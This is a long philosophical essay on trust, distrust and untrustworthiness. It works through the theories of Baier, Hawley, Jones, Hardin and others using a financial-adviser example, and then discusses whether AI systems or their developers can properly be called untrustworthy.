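# Kinds of untrustworthiness and how users calibrate their trust in AI systems

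## Trust, reliance and four reasons why someone may fail you

Trust is an attitude that people hold towards those they depend on. Patients trust surgeons, savers trust financial advisers, and people who ask an artificial intelligence (AI) system medical or legal questions often talk of trusting it. Untrustworthiness is the property that makes distrust fitting. An adviser may be untrustworthy because they lack the skill the job needs, earn more by advising badly, give way to a threat, or don't care. The remedy depends on the reason. Training helps with missing skill but not with indifference, and a client who learns that commission biased the advice may only need an adviser who charges a flat fee.

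Psychologists have studied trust since the 1950s, but philosophers came to it later. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier complained of a "strange silence" on the topic in moral philosophy. Much of the later debate starts from distinctions in that article.

### Reliance and trust

To rely on someone to do something is to act on the supposition that they will do it. Katherine Hawley adopted this definition from Richard Holton, according to *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, a paper on Hawley's theory. Reliance leaves room for doubt, since a person can plan around an event without feeling certain that it will happen, as *Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains. People can also rely on things other than people. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of relying on a chair to hold you and on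 the weather not to turn suddenly cold. Many philosophers, however, deny that anyone trusts a chair.

Baier distinguished trust from reliance by what happens when things go wrong. The philosopher Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Had he slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because they were counting only on his habits. Someone who trusts another person counts on that person's good will, and so risks betrayal.

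People often trust and rely on someone at the same time. Baier imagines a local shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there after their trust has gone. They rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him take precautions. They may also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't reduce his profits. An onlooker could not tell from a purchase alone which of these attitudes lay behind it.

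Most philosophers accept that trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what. Baier says it is good will, while Hawley argued that it is a commitment, explicit or implied by a role, that gives others a claim on what one does. In an example of Hawley's that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a colleague misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work, and someone else comes to rely on the leftovers. If the two have taken to eating together, and the colleague has described tomorrow's lunch and heard how much the other looks forward to it, a missing lunch starts to seem like something that needs an apology, even though the food and the habit are the same. The two theories disagree about which people count as untrustworthy, but either is enough to explain why betrayal hurts differently from a chair breaking.

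### Trusting someone with something

People seldom trust anyone with everything. Trust is usually a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X or trusts B in a domain such as tax or childcare. In Baier's version, A trusts B with a valued thing C, and she used this to explain a failure that involves no ill will. A babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. Even if he meant well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, because nobody had entrusted him with decorating the house.

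Not everyone treats three-place trust (A trusts B to do X) as basic. The philosopher Paul Faulkner points out that an infant trusts its mother without thinking of any particular task, and concludes that two-place trust (A trusts B) is more basic. But the three-place form is more useful for diagnosing a failure, because it requires us to specify what the person was supposed to do.

Trusting someone within a domain involves relying on both their competence and their willingness to do the job. A surgeon can be unsafe because they cannot operate well or because they do not care whether the patient recovers. Trust also makes people vulnerable, since it leaves the person they trust some freedom to decide how to do the job. Baier called this freedom discretion and thought it made trust both valuable and dangerous. A plumber, for example, has to judge how to fix the pipes. If he judges incompetently,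 carelessly or against the customer's interests, he can pass the result off as an honest decision that turned out badly and keep the customer's trust.

### Distrust

Distrusting someone is more than not relying on them, because distrust accuses them of something. In Hawley's best-known example, she does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, yet it would be wrong, even offensive, to say that she distrusts them in this respect. If they did bring a bottle, she would have no reason to apologise for not having counted on it. Jason D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* (2020) contrasts this with discovering that you have distrusted someone wrongly, which calls for remorse and a request for forgiveness. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* (2021) offers the comparison of not relying on a table to tell the time, which need not imply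 any criticism of the table.

On Hawley's account, the colleagues are not distrusted because they never committed to providing champagne. To distrust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and yet not rely on her to meet it. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* gives a good counterexample. Alice promises to water Ethel's plants during a holiday, but Ethel gives the job to Alistair because he has been having a hard time and it would get him out of the house. Ethel believes Alice has a commitment and does not rely on her to meet it, yet she plainly does not distrust Alice. The paper therefore adds that distrust requires the lack of reliance to come from reservations about whether the other person can be relied on. Similarly, some users who ignore an AI system's advice may do so for reasons unrelated to distrust.

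There is a wide middle ground between trust and distrust. D'Cruz neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues with financial planning, because he has no evidence either way. In other cases, neither attitude is appropriate. Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, describes someone who trusts a colleague to remind her when a meeting starts and is annoyed when the colleague doesn't. The colleague had no obligation to remind her, so trust was a mistake, as distrust would have been.

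### One bad recommendation, four causes

Suppose a financial adviser recommends a fund that has high fees and suits the client poorly, and the client buys it and loses money. The client has a legitimate complaint, because the adviser committed herself to advising in the client's interest when she took on the role. But we don't yet know why she recommended the fund.

She may have mistaken a yearly fee for a one-off charge and honestly believed that the fund was cheap. This is *incapacity*, failure because the agent lacks the skill, knowledge or self-knowledge that the task needs. Self-knowledge belongs in the definition because an adviser who knows that she cannot judge a fund can say so. Hawley counts a grandly overconfident person as untrustworthy, however nice he is, because he overestimates his skills and later disappoints people. She thinks many people fail in honest ways like this much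 more often than through deliberate dishonesty. According to a summary of *Trustworthiness*, a chapter in her 2019 book, a trustworthy person must not let her commitments outstrip her competence.

The adviser may instead have read the fund correctly and recommended it because it pays her commission. An *incentive* is a reward or penalty that encourages someone to act against the interests of a person relying on them. This adviser has the skill she needs, and might have given excellent advice if every fund had paid her the same. She is motivated by profit, as the shopkeeper was, but his customers could rely on that motive because it happened to favour safe food, whereas hers favours a bad fund.

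In another version of the example, the adviser earns no commission, but an hour before the meeting her manager threatened to dismiss her unless she sold the fund that day. *Situational pressure* is a feature of the circumstances, such as haste, a threat or an order, that makes failure more likely. Hawley (2020), in *How To Be Trustworthy*, argues that tough circumstances can make trustworthiness difficult for people who mean well, and that it comes more easily to those with good health, money and stable surroundings. An adviser with a year's savings can defy her manager more easily than one who is behind with the rent. A threat of dismissal is also a penalty, so the line between situational pressure and incentive is blurry. The two versions differ mostly in that the commission is there every working day, while the threat was limited to one morning.

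In the last version, she picked the fund because it was at the top of the pile. Nobody threatened her, the fund paid her nothing extra, and she understood it well enough. She never cares how her clients fare. This indifference is a *disposition*, a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations, so better pay or a kinder manager would not make her care.

The client sees the same recommendation and the same loss whichever of the four causes is at work, and the adviser, like Baier's plumber, can describe any of them as an honest judgment that went wrong. The causes also combine. For example, a threat may make her hurry and misread the fee. Commission tempts many advisers, but it will influence an indifferent one more than one who cares about her clients' losses. Looking for a single cause can therefore be a mistake, since finding that the adviser earned a commission doesn't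 rule out that she also misread the fee.

A single failure does not show that the adviser is untrustworthy. Competent people sometimes misread documents, a severe enough threat would make many otherwise honest people act dishonestly, and sound advice can lose money when markets fall. Baier wrote that a person who trusts needs some willingness to forgive unfortunate outcomes, and more of it the more discretion the other has. She also saw a danger in this willingness, because what a tactful client forgives as a slip may be a well-disguised abuse. Success does not prove that an adviser is trustworthy either, since the indifferent adviser will sometimes pick a good fund just because it is at the top of the pile.

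### How people judge trustworthiness

Psychologists mostly study trust by asking what the trusting person perceives. The model they use most often comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Predictability alone is not enough for trust in this sense. Employees can predict that a certain boss will always punish whoever brings bad news, but that doesn't make them willing to take a risk on him.

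Three perceived qualities feed trust in their model, together with the trusting person's general readiness to trust others:

- *Ability* is the set of skills and competencies that lets someone have influence in a particular domain. An excellent technical analyst may have no gift for dealing with customers.
- *Benevolence* is the extent to which someone seems to want to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive.
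- *Integrity* is the perception that someone adheres to principles which the person trusting them finds acceptable. Consistency does not suffice, since a person can be consistently selfish.

Each quality is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A mentor may be able and honest but have no attachment to a junior colleague. The junior would then be unwise to confess mistakes to him, because he might use the information to help the company at the junior's expense. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people know little about each other's benevolence. They also proposed that each outcome of trusting someone changes how the truster sees the three qualities. Their article reviews earlier work and offers propositions for others to test, but it reports no new data.

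The three qualities do not correspond one-to-one with the four causes. Misreading the fund lowers the client's view of the adviser's ability. Commission and indifference can both lower perceived benevolence, so a researcher cannot tell from a low benevolence score which of them the client had in mind. The model has no scale for pressure and treats it as context, in an example about a middle manager whose decision seems inconsistent with earlier ones. According to Mayer and colleagues, employees doubt the manager's integrity only until they learn that the order came from above. That may be too generous, because some employees would ask why the manager obeyed, as the client might ask why the adviser gave in to the threat.

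Perceptions of trustworthiness can also be reasonable but wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which may rest on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is trust in someone who is in fact trustworthy. If an adviser with a spotless twenty-year record secretly began taking bribes last week, her client's trust is justified but not well-grounded.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a user trusts an AI system and how much the system deserves that trust. A user who believes everything an unreliable system produces is poorly calibrated, and so is one who refuses help from a reliable system. Researchers measure this mismatch in several ways.

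## What the main theories of trust count as untrustworthy

Whether a client has judged her adviser correctly depends on what trustworthiness is, and philosophers disagree about that. Most have written about trust and left trustworthiness implicit. Karen Jones's *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of an article published in 2012, argues that philosophers should work out the two ideas together, because trust is a fitting response to trustworthy people, as fear is to dangerous things. If trust is an expectation of good will, for instance, then a person without good will is untrustworthy. We can use the same reasoning to work out whether the adviser who recommended the bad fund is untrustworthy under each theory of trust, and the answer often depends on why she recommended it.

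### Risk and self-interest

The simplest theory treats trust as an estimate of risk. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined it as the probability we assign to someone doing something that affects us, before we can monitor whether they do it. People are trustworthy if they are likely enough to benefit us, or at least not to harm us, that we would consider cooperating with them, and untrustworthy otherwise. The causes of their behaviour matter only because they affect this probability. An adviser who often misreads fees is untrustworthy, and so is one whose commissions regularly lead her to recommend bad funds. A threat that lasts one morning makes an adviser untrustworthy for that morning. Since "likely enough" presumably depends on the stakes, the same adviser could be trustworthy with a hundred pounds but not with a pension.

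Jones thinks this concept is useless. Fear, habit, vanity, virtue and self-interest can all make someone likely to do a thing, so people who are trustworthy in Gambetta's sense may have nothing else in common, and nobody could say in general how to encourage trustworthiness. That seems a little harsh, because a client who only wants to know whether to buy the fund might be content with a probability. But if the probability is low, she won't learn from it how to raise it. And on Gambetta's account, an adviser who behaves well only because a regulator is watching is as trustworthy as one who would behave well anyway.

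The political theorist Russell Hardin held that you are trustworthy towards me in some matter when it is in your interest to take my interests into account, usually because you want our relationship to continue. Your interests then "encapsulate" mine, or at least those I am counting on you to advance. An adviser who hopes to keep a client for thirty years therefore has a reason to recommend decent funds. A commission worth more to her than the client's future business makes her untrustworthy, and a threat of dismissal can do the same. Hardin's theory explains incapacity less well. An adviser who misreads a fee may still have every interest in keeping her client, so Hardin has to require competence separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that requirement as common ground.

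### Removing the reward or the threat

Jones's main argument against Hardin starts from how people deliberate. In her sense, people take something as a reason when they give it a role in justifying what they do. People can take the same thing as a reason because of different background conditions. A friend and a conscientious doctor may both give weight to the thought "he's counting on me", the friend out of affection and the doctor because responding to patients in this way is part of being a good doctor. Affection and conscientiousness explain why the thought carries weight with them, but the thought is still their reason. If a background condition makes someone responsive to a reason, that person will tend to notice the reason and act on it.

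Fear works differently. A frightened person keeps careful track of what the other person expects of her because falling short would bring punishment. Jones argues that if she learned she would not be punished on this occasion, she would stop responding to his dependence on her, even if she were as afraid of him as ever. His expectations mattered to her only as a sign of what would provoke punishment.

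Self-interest fails in the same way, as Jones shows with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* that Hardin himself had used. A merchant called Trifonov and an army officer use army funds for private gain, and Trifonov keeps his side of the arrangement while both of them profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov refuses to return the money he has borrowed and denies that there was ever an arrangement. The officer is still counting on him, and the only change is that the arrangement no longer brings a profit. Trifonov was never responsive to the officer's dependence on him, though his interests led him to act for a time as if he were.

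Hardin could reply that his theory describes Trifonov well, as a man who was trustworthy only while he had an interest in the relationship. That may be enough for a lender who wants to know whether he will be repaid this month. But the officer would say that he had misjudged Trifonov from the start, not that a trustworthy man had changed, and Jones can explain why he would be right.

Her argument contains a test that also works outside novels. The test is whether someone's good conduct would continue if the reward or threat behind it were removed while the other person still depended on them just as much. An adviser who recommends good funds only because they happen to pay the best commission would fail, even if every client she has had is satisfied.

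A reward or threat doesn't by itself determine whether someone is trustworthy. Kelsall describes a regulator that must treat three organisations identically. One is untrustworthy, so all three face tight rules, but the regulator believes the other two would keep their commitments if the rules were lifted. It can trust those two even while coercing them. Jones acknowledges that motives can also be mixed, as when someone meets the expectations of a stern but revered father.

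Hardin's theory also has a problem while a relationship lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He has an interest in the relationship and serves enough of their interests to preserve it, but he can ignore their interest in not being objectified as long as they don't find out. If they did find out, they would not call him trustworthy.

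### Good will and dependence

For Baier, someone is untrustworthy if she lacks either good will or competence. In lectures at Princeton in 1991, she argued that if I do what you trust me to do only because I fear the consequences of being caught, learning this would give you good enough reason to stop trusting me, although you might go on relying on me. She also thought that a trustworthy person does not calculate too closely what she could gain by letting others down.

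Baier's examples show how incapacity and pressure can each undermine trust. In an exercise that some psychotherapists use, a patient falls backwards into the arms of a fellow patient who has said "Trust me!" but turns out to be too weak to hold her. He meant her no harm and overestimated his strength. In the other example, angry magpies attack Baier and a male escort she is relying on for protection, and he instinctively ducks behind her. She blames him, but blames herself more for believing the myth that men protect women. His good will might be real when he is not under attack, so it is hard to say whether he is untrustworthy on her theory or only less brave than she had assumed.

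Commission looks like a simpler case, because an adviser who puts her own profit first is not acting out of good will. Shemmer (2025), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, reads Baier less strictly, as requiring no particular type of motive so long as the motives for keeping trust override those for breaking it. On this reading, an adviser could earn commission and still be trustworthy if her concern for clients, or her professional pride, was reliably stronger than her interest in the commission.

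The main difficulty is defining good will. If it means friendly feeling, it is too strict a requirement. Jones describes an irritating morning when she snarls at everyone but still comes through for some of the people counting on her. If good will also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, Jones says it becomes a "meaningless catch all" for any decent motive, including motives unrelated to the person who trusts. She once held a good-will theory and gave it up for this reason.

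She replaced it with what she calls basic trustworthiness. B is trustworthy towards A in a domain if and only if B is competent in that domain and would take the fact that A is counting on her there as a compelling reason to act. Other reasons can outweigh a compelling reason, but not easily. B may respond out of affection or professional conscience, or simply because someone is counting on her. An untrustworthy person lacks the competence or gives too little weight to the fact that someone is counting on her.

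Competence in Jones's sense includes some social skill, because B has to notice that A is counting on her and roughly what for. People who rarely notice this often let others down, while people who see it everywhere become meddlesome. Jones also describes a more demanding "rich" trustworthiness, which requires people to know the limits of their competence and to signal correctly what others can count on them for. An adviser who misreads one fee may still be competent if something unusual explains the mistake. If she regularly misreads fees and still presents herself as an expert, she lacks both kinds of trustworthiness.

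Jones says more about incentives than Baier does. She thinks most people are "almost trustworthy" in a great many domains. They see that someone is counting on them and treat that as a reason to act, but other things they care about outweigh it. Reducing a conflict of interest can therefore make them trustworthy without changing their characters. An adviser on commission may be almost trustworthy in this sense, but an indifferent adviser is not, because she doesn't treat the client's dependence as a reason at all.

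Jones allows that a trustworthy person can give in to pressure. On her account, a trustworthy person either does what she is trusted to do or has a good excuse, and one good excuse is that abnormal circumstances gave her an even more compelling reason not to do it. If the adviser's children would have gone hungry if she had lost her job, she may have given her client's dependence its proper weight and still sold the fund. Jones admits that untrustworthy people can hide behind such claims and that observers will often disagree about them, but she regards this as a fact about trustworthiness and not a fault in her definition.

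### Broken commitments

Hawley holds that to be trustworthy in some respect, it is "enough to behave in accordance with one's commitment, regardless of motive" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Untrustworthiness is then a failure to live up to one's commitments. In *Trustworthiness*, she argues that a trustworthy person must be cautious about taking on new commitments and diligent in fulfilling existing ones.

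Over-commitment can therefore make a well-meaning person untrustworthy, just as overconfidence can. A colleague who agrees to everything will eventually let somebody down. He cannot solve the problem by refusing everyone, because Hawley points out that people who take on too few commitments make bad friends, colleagues and parents. Friendships and jobs also commit people to taking on some further commitments, so refusing them all can itself break a commitment.

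Hawley's theory is therefore strict about incapacity, because the adviser who couldn't read a fee schedule should not have taken the job. It is equally strict about pressure, since the adviser who gave in to her manager broke her commitment whatever she intended. Calling an adviser untrustworthy need not mean calling her a bad person, because Hawley denies that trustworthiness is simply a matter of good character. Commission counts against an adviser only if it leads her to advise badly, so one who takes it and still gives every client sound advice is as trustworthy as a colleague who earns none.

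Hawley argues that bad motives are neither necessary nor sufficient for distrust, so trustworthiness shouldn't be explained by good motives. She imagines a deeply honourable person campaigning to have her imprisoned for real and heinous crimes. He bears her ill will and she can't rely on him for help, but he is open about what he is doing and she has no need to distrust him. Someone who lies and cheats to get what they want, however, deserves distrust even if they bear nobody ill will.

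Kelsall (2022), in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, gives two examples that support the opposing intuition. In the first, Charlie promises to keep John's secret and does so, but only to win favour with John, who is rich and wrongly believes that Charlie is a close friend. In the second, Count Dracula's servant Renfield never fails his master, because he is terrified of him and wants to live for ever, whereas Van Helsing stands by his friends out of loyalty but could, in unlikely circumstances, abandon them. It seems wrong to call Charlie trustworthy or to consider Renfield more trustworthy than Van Helsing, but Hawley's account apparently implies both.

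Kelsall nevertheless takes her side against theories that build a motive into trustworthiness, arguing that people trust one another *as* something, such as a friend or an accountant, and that this relationship determines whether motives matter. John trusted Charlie as a friend, and a friend who is only after your money has failed you as a friend even if he keeps your secret. A client may not expect a friend's motives from her adviser. The reply is persuasive about Charlie, and it explains why people disagree about professionals, since some clients think of their adviser as a friend and others as someone who provides a service.

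D'Cruz raises a harder case for Hawley. You face a difficult lawsuit, and your nephew, who has just earned his law degree, urges you to let him represent you. You don't doubt his commitment, but you turn him down because he is too inexperienced. Hawley's definition counts this as distrust, because you recognise his commitment but don't rely on it. The amendment that dealt with the promise to water Ethel's plants doesn't help, because you have reservations about whether you can rely on him.

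D'Cruz thinks distrust is appropriate if the nephew is using you to launch his practice, or if he means well but is ignoring a professional duty to know the limits of his expertise. Hawley can easily accept the second verdict, because the nephew has committed to more than he is competent to do. But declining an offer from a modest nephew who admits that he is a beginner doesn't seem to involve distrust, and Hawley's definition of distrust needs another amendment to allow for this.

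Competence also causes trouble for Hawley's definition of trust. In an example from *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (Tallant 2022), Elizabeth has ordered food for an important work dinner when a friend texts her that the caterers have a dire record. They are sincere and well-meaning but incompetent. It is too late to arrange anything else, so she carries on and hopes. She still believes that they have a commitment and still relies on them, so she trusts them by Hawley's definition, even though she now expects no food to arrive. Tallant concludes that trust requires believing that the other person would do what they are relied on to do. He also replaces commitment with obligation, so trusting someone to do something means believing that they ought to do it and would do it if called upon.

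To explain why she prefers commitments, Hawley imagines two armed strangers meeting in a Wild West desert, where nobody has promised to respect anyone's life. If one shoots the other, he does something terrible and violates an obligation, but she denies that he shows himself to be untrustworthy. Tallant grants that trust may be inappropriate in the desert, but points out that one stranger could still trust the other if he believed that people ought not to shoot each other there.

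Andrew Kirton's shipwreck case is another problem for Hawley's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an enlisted man was in the water after his navy ship sank. The rescuers had a commitment to save officers first, but the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their commitment. They kept it, nearly letting him drown, and he felt betrayed. If his feeling was justified, people can betray someone by keeping a commitment.

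Hawley has two possible replies. She could say that the sailor misunderstood what the rescuers were committed to, since she holds that trustworthy people need not live up to unreasonable expectations. But expecting a rescuer to pick up a drowning man first is not obviously unreasonable. The better reply is that anyone who sets out to rescue people has an implicit commitment to those in most danger. If so, the rescuers kept one commitment by breaking another. This saves the theory but makes it harder to apply, because an observer can't tell who has been untrustworthy without deciding which unspoken commitments exist.

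Even an explicit commitment can leave open what a trustworthy person should do. In Shemmer's example, you agree to look after your friends' baby for two hours and warn them that you have a train to catch. They don't come back. You could miss your meeting, leave the baby with a neighbour you barely know, or take her with you to London. Honouring the spirit of your commitment rules out some terrible options but doesn't settle which of these three to take. Shemmer proposes, roughly, that you should do what the parents would have wanted, given their aims, if they had foreseen the situation. He thinks every existing theory of trustworthiness needs some addition of this sort.

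### Trustworthiness as a virtue

Nancy Nyquist Potter treats trustworthiness as a virtue in Aristotle's sense, a settled character trait that lies between excess and deficiency. She distinguishes specific trustworthiness, which people have within particular relationships, from full trustworthiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fully trustworthy person is someone others can count on, because of the sort of person she is, to take proper care of what they entrust to her. On this view, an untrustworthy person has a flaw of character. Potter also expects fully trustworthy people to take their epistemic responsibilities seriously. An adviser who admits that she can't judge a fund may therefore be fully trustworthy, but one who never bothers to check is not. Giving in once to a severe threat need not reveal such a flaw. Psychologists dispute how far people have stable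 characters at all.

One objection to counting trustworthiness as a virtue is that it can serve evil. Baier observed that a death squad may consist of wholly trustworthy coworkers. Jones does not think this is decisive, since courage is still a virtue even though brave people can fight for bad causes. Her own objection uses the example of a spy who infiltrates the command of a genocidal enemy. The enemy counts on the spy to advance its plans, while the liberation army counts on the spy to stop them. The spy has to be untrustworthy to one in order to be trustworthy to the other.

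Jones argues that justice may require someone to lie but honesty cannot, whereas trustworthiness can require someone to let down a person who is counting on her. A spy faces a deeper conflict than having too little time to help two people, because the two groups counting on the spy want contradictory things. Someone who gives up a loyalty no longer has anything to be disloyal to, but changing sides doesn't remove the spy's conflict, because the enemy goes on counting on the spy regardless. Jones concludes that trustworthiness isn't a virtue, because a virtue cannot demand its own opposite.

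The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two answers for Potter. She could say that the spy disappoints the enemy's trust without being untrustworthy, or that the spy is untrustworthy only in the specific sense. The second answer seems right, because nobody would think worse of the spy's character. But it means that a client has to ask whether an adviser is trustworthy towards him as well as whether she has good character. An adviser with good character may still be untrustworthy towards a client who wants something that her other clients are counting on her to prevent.

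### Starting from distrust

A theory of distrust also implies an account of untrustworthiness, since untrustworthiness is what makes distrust fitting. To show that Hawley's theory of distrust is missing something, D'Cruz uses the example of a financier who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. The financier believes that the borrowers have a commitment to repay, expects them to fail and does not rely on them, so he distrusts them by Hawley's definition. But he hopes they will default. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be essentially defensive, a response to someone as a threat. A defender of Hawley could accept this and keep her account of untrustworthiness, because borrowers who take on debts they can't repay are untrustworthy by her standard, whether or not a bystander profits.

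D'Cruz's own 2019 definition includes this defensive element. Distrust is a tendency to withdraw from relying on people, or from being vulnerable to them, when one expects something of them as a matter of right, because one sees them as "malevolent, incompetent, or lacking integrity". Seeing someone as incompetent is therefore enough for distrust. An adviser who lets commission decide her advice plausibly lacks integrity, but one who gives in to a threat is harder to classify, since she may be neither malevolent nor incompetent and may have resisted for longer than most people would. D'Cruz expects suspected ill will to provoke resentment, and doubts about competence to produce something more like wariness or vexation.

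Meena Krishnamurthy's account, drawn from the political writings of Martin Luther King Jr., covers untrustworthiness caused by pressure much more easily. She defines distrust as the confident belief that others will not act justly. In D'Cruz's summary of her argument, King thought white moderates had the right reasons for acting justly, but he distrusted them because fear and inertia kept them passive. On this account, fear or ignorance is enough to make people untrustworthy, even if they bear no ill will.

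D'Cruz objects that people often distrust without predicting any particular failure. A patient may suspect that her doctor is inattentive, or too fond of gifts from drug companies, without having any idea what will go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Krishnamurthy's behalf that she was only trying to explain how distrust can move people to resist tyranny, and that a confident belief can do this well. Tallant disagrees with her more directly, because he thinks distrust requires uncertainty. If Marcy has told Jack that she will lie about having poisoned Sam, Tallant denies that Jack distrusts her to tell the truth, because Jack knows she won't. But by the same reasoning, Elizabeth doesn't distrust her caterers, who have a terrible record, once she is sure they will fail. That is an odd conclusion, so Krishnamurthy seems closer to the truth, at least about whether distrust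 can be confident.

### Where the theories disagree

The table applies the theories to the adviser, one cause at a time. None of these philosophers discusses her, so the entries follow from their definitions. The philosophers disagree most about pressure, which Jones is more willing than Hawley to accept as an excuse. They also disagree about indifference, because Gambetta, Hardin and Hawley can all call an adviser trustworthy even if she doesn't care what happens to her clients.

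| Theory | She misread the fee (incapacity) | She wanted the commission (incentive) | Her manager threatened her (pressure) | She didn't care (disposition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Untrustworthy if she is likely to do it again | Untrustworthy if it makes bad advice likely | Untrustworthy while the threat lasts | Untrustworthy only if it makes bad advice likely |
| Encapsulated interest | Depends on a separate requirement of competence | Untrustworthy if the commission outweighs her interest in keeping the client | Untrustworthy if the threat outweighs that interest | Untrustworthy only if she has no interest in keeping the client |
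| Good will | Untrustworthy if she lacks competence, however kind she is | Untrustworthy if profit overrides her good will | Unclear, since her good will may be real but weaker than fear | Untrustworthy |
| Responsiveness to dependence | Untrustworthy unless something unusual explains the slip | Untrustworthy, though perhaps only just | Excused if the threat was serious enough | Untrustworthy |
| Commitment | Untrustworthy for taking on work she couldn't do | Untrustworthy because she advised badly, not because of her motive | Untrustworthy, though perhaps not to blame | Untrustworthy only if she breaks her commitments |
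| Virtue | Untrustworthy if she was careless about what she knew | Untrustworthy if greed is part of her character | Not untrustworthy if giving in was out of character | Untrustworthy |
| Distrust as defensive withdrawal (D'Cruz) | Untrustworthy if incompetent | Untrustworthy if she lacks integrity | Unclear, unless giving in shows a lack of integrity | Untrustworthy if indifference counts as a lack of integrity |
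| Distrust as confident belief in injustice (Krishnamurthy) | Untrustworthy if her ignorance will lead her to act unjustly | Untrustworthy if she will act unjustly for money | Untrustworthy if fear will lead her to act unjustly | Untrustworthy if she will act unjustly |

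## Deciding whether the AI system or its developer is untrustworthy

Suppose the client asks an AI assistant instead of a human adviser, and it recommends the same bad fund. The assistant may have got the fees wrong, or its developer may take money from the fund's managers. The client has to work out whose failure it was before asking why the advice was bad. Some philosophers think a machine cannot be untrustworthy, which would settle part of the question.

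### The category-mistake argument

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which call for everything involved in an AI system's life cycle to be trustworthy, including the technology itself. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called this idea "conceptual nonsense". In extracts from his article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he writes that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that good, robust AI would only help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively.

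Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument behind this objection, although they don't accept it:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or good will, or adheres to moral obligations towards the person trusting it.
2. AI systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

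By the same reasoning, AI systems cannot be untrustworthy either. Calling a chatbot untrustworthy would be a category mistake, like calling a number green.

The philosopher Mark Ryan defends both premises in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he thinks trust also requires that the other party could betray us, not just disappoint us as a broken lift might, and that we expect it to act from good will or a normative commitment.

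Ryan also discusses a harder case, in which the philosopher Herman Tavani imagines being driven by a robot chauffeur while his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses to go through a red light and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down but admits that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, because its software left it no freedom to act otherwise. Ryan concludes that only full moral agents can betray anyone.

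Ryan argues that nothing matters to an AI system, so it cannot be motivated by the thought that someone is counting on it. He also argues that people cannot properly blame it. He worries that treating AI systems as responsible would let their developers escape responsibility. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision-making causes a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to reply that the car had decided for itself.

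This is a good reason to hold manufacturers responsible, but it doesn't show that calling the car untrustworthy is a mistake. A manufacturer can be to blame for making an untrustworthy car, just as it can for making an unsafe one. The first premise is also true only on some theories of trust. On Gambetta's theory, an AI system is untrustworthy if it is too likely to let us down, and its motives don't matter. Ryan replies that such theories describe only reliance.

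The second premise is harder to reject. Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and current assistants can do much more. But handling a wider range of tasks doesn't by itself give a system feelings or make it a proper target of blame. Zanotti and colleagues allow that a future system might have consciousness and free will, though they regard this as conjecture.

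Someone who accepts the argument can still find the cause of a failure inside the system. In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis deny that voice assistants can have obligations to their users, and recommend testing the reliability of each component instead. For example, a noisy room may expose an incapacity in speech recognition. A system can also have a disposition in the weak sense that glass is disposed to break, but on this view it cannot be greedy or indifferent. If developers train it with a badly chosen reward, the people who chose that reward are to blame.

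### Replies to the argument

The mildest view is that trusting an AI system means trusting the people around it. According to *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy agents. People often act against the company when its system fails, which fits this view. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis mention an American couple who sued Google because Google Maps had led them into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers injured and robbed them.

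Ryan could accept most of this, since he thinks people can trust companies and their staff. In his example, eBay's users rely on its algorithms but trust eBay. On either view, the system may be incapable, but only people can have bad incentives or be indifferent. In practice, the right people are hard to identify. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues point out in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024) that one company may develop a model and another may turn it into an application. A user who asks whether "the developer" is trustworthy may therefore be asking about several companies.

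Another reply is to define trust differently. According to Zanotti and colleagues, Ferrario and colleagues hold that a doctor trusts a medical AI system when she is willing to rely on it without seeking further information about what it can do. At first she checks its performance and updates her beliefs about it, and she comes to trust it when she stops checking. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen similarly holds that trust is an unquestioning attitude. On these views, a system would presumably be untrustworthy if it was unsafe to use without checking, whatever the reason. We could say that it was incapable, or that it had a lasting tendency to favour certain answers, without supposing that it had any motives.

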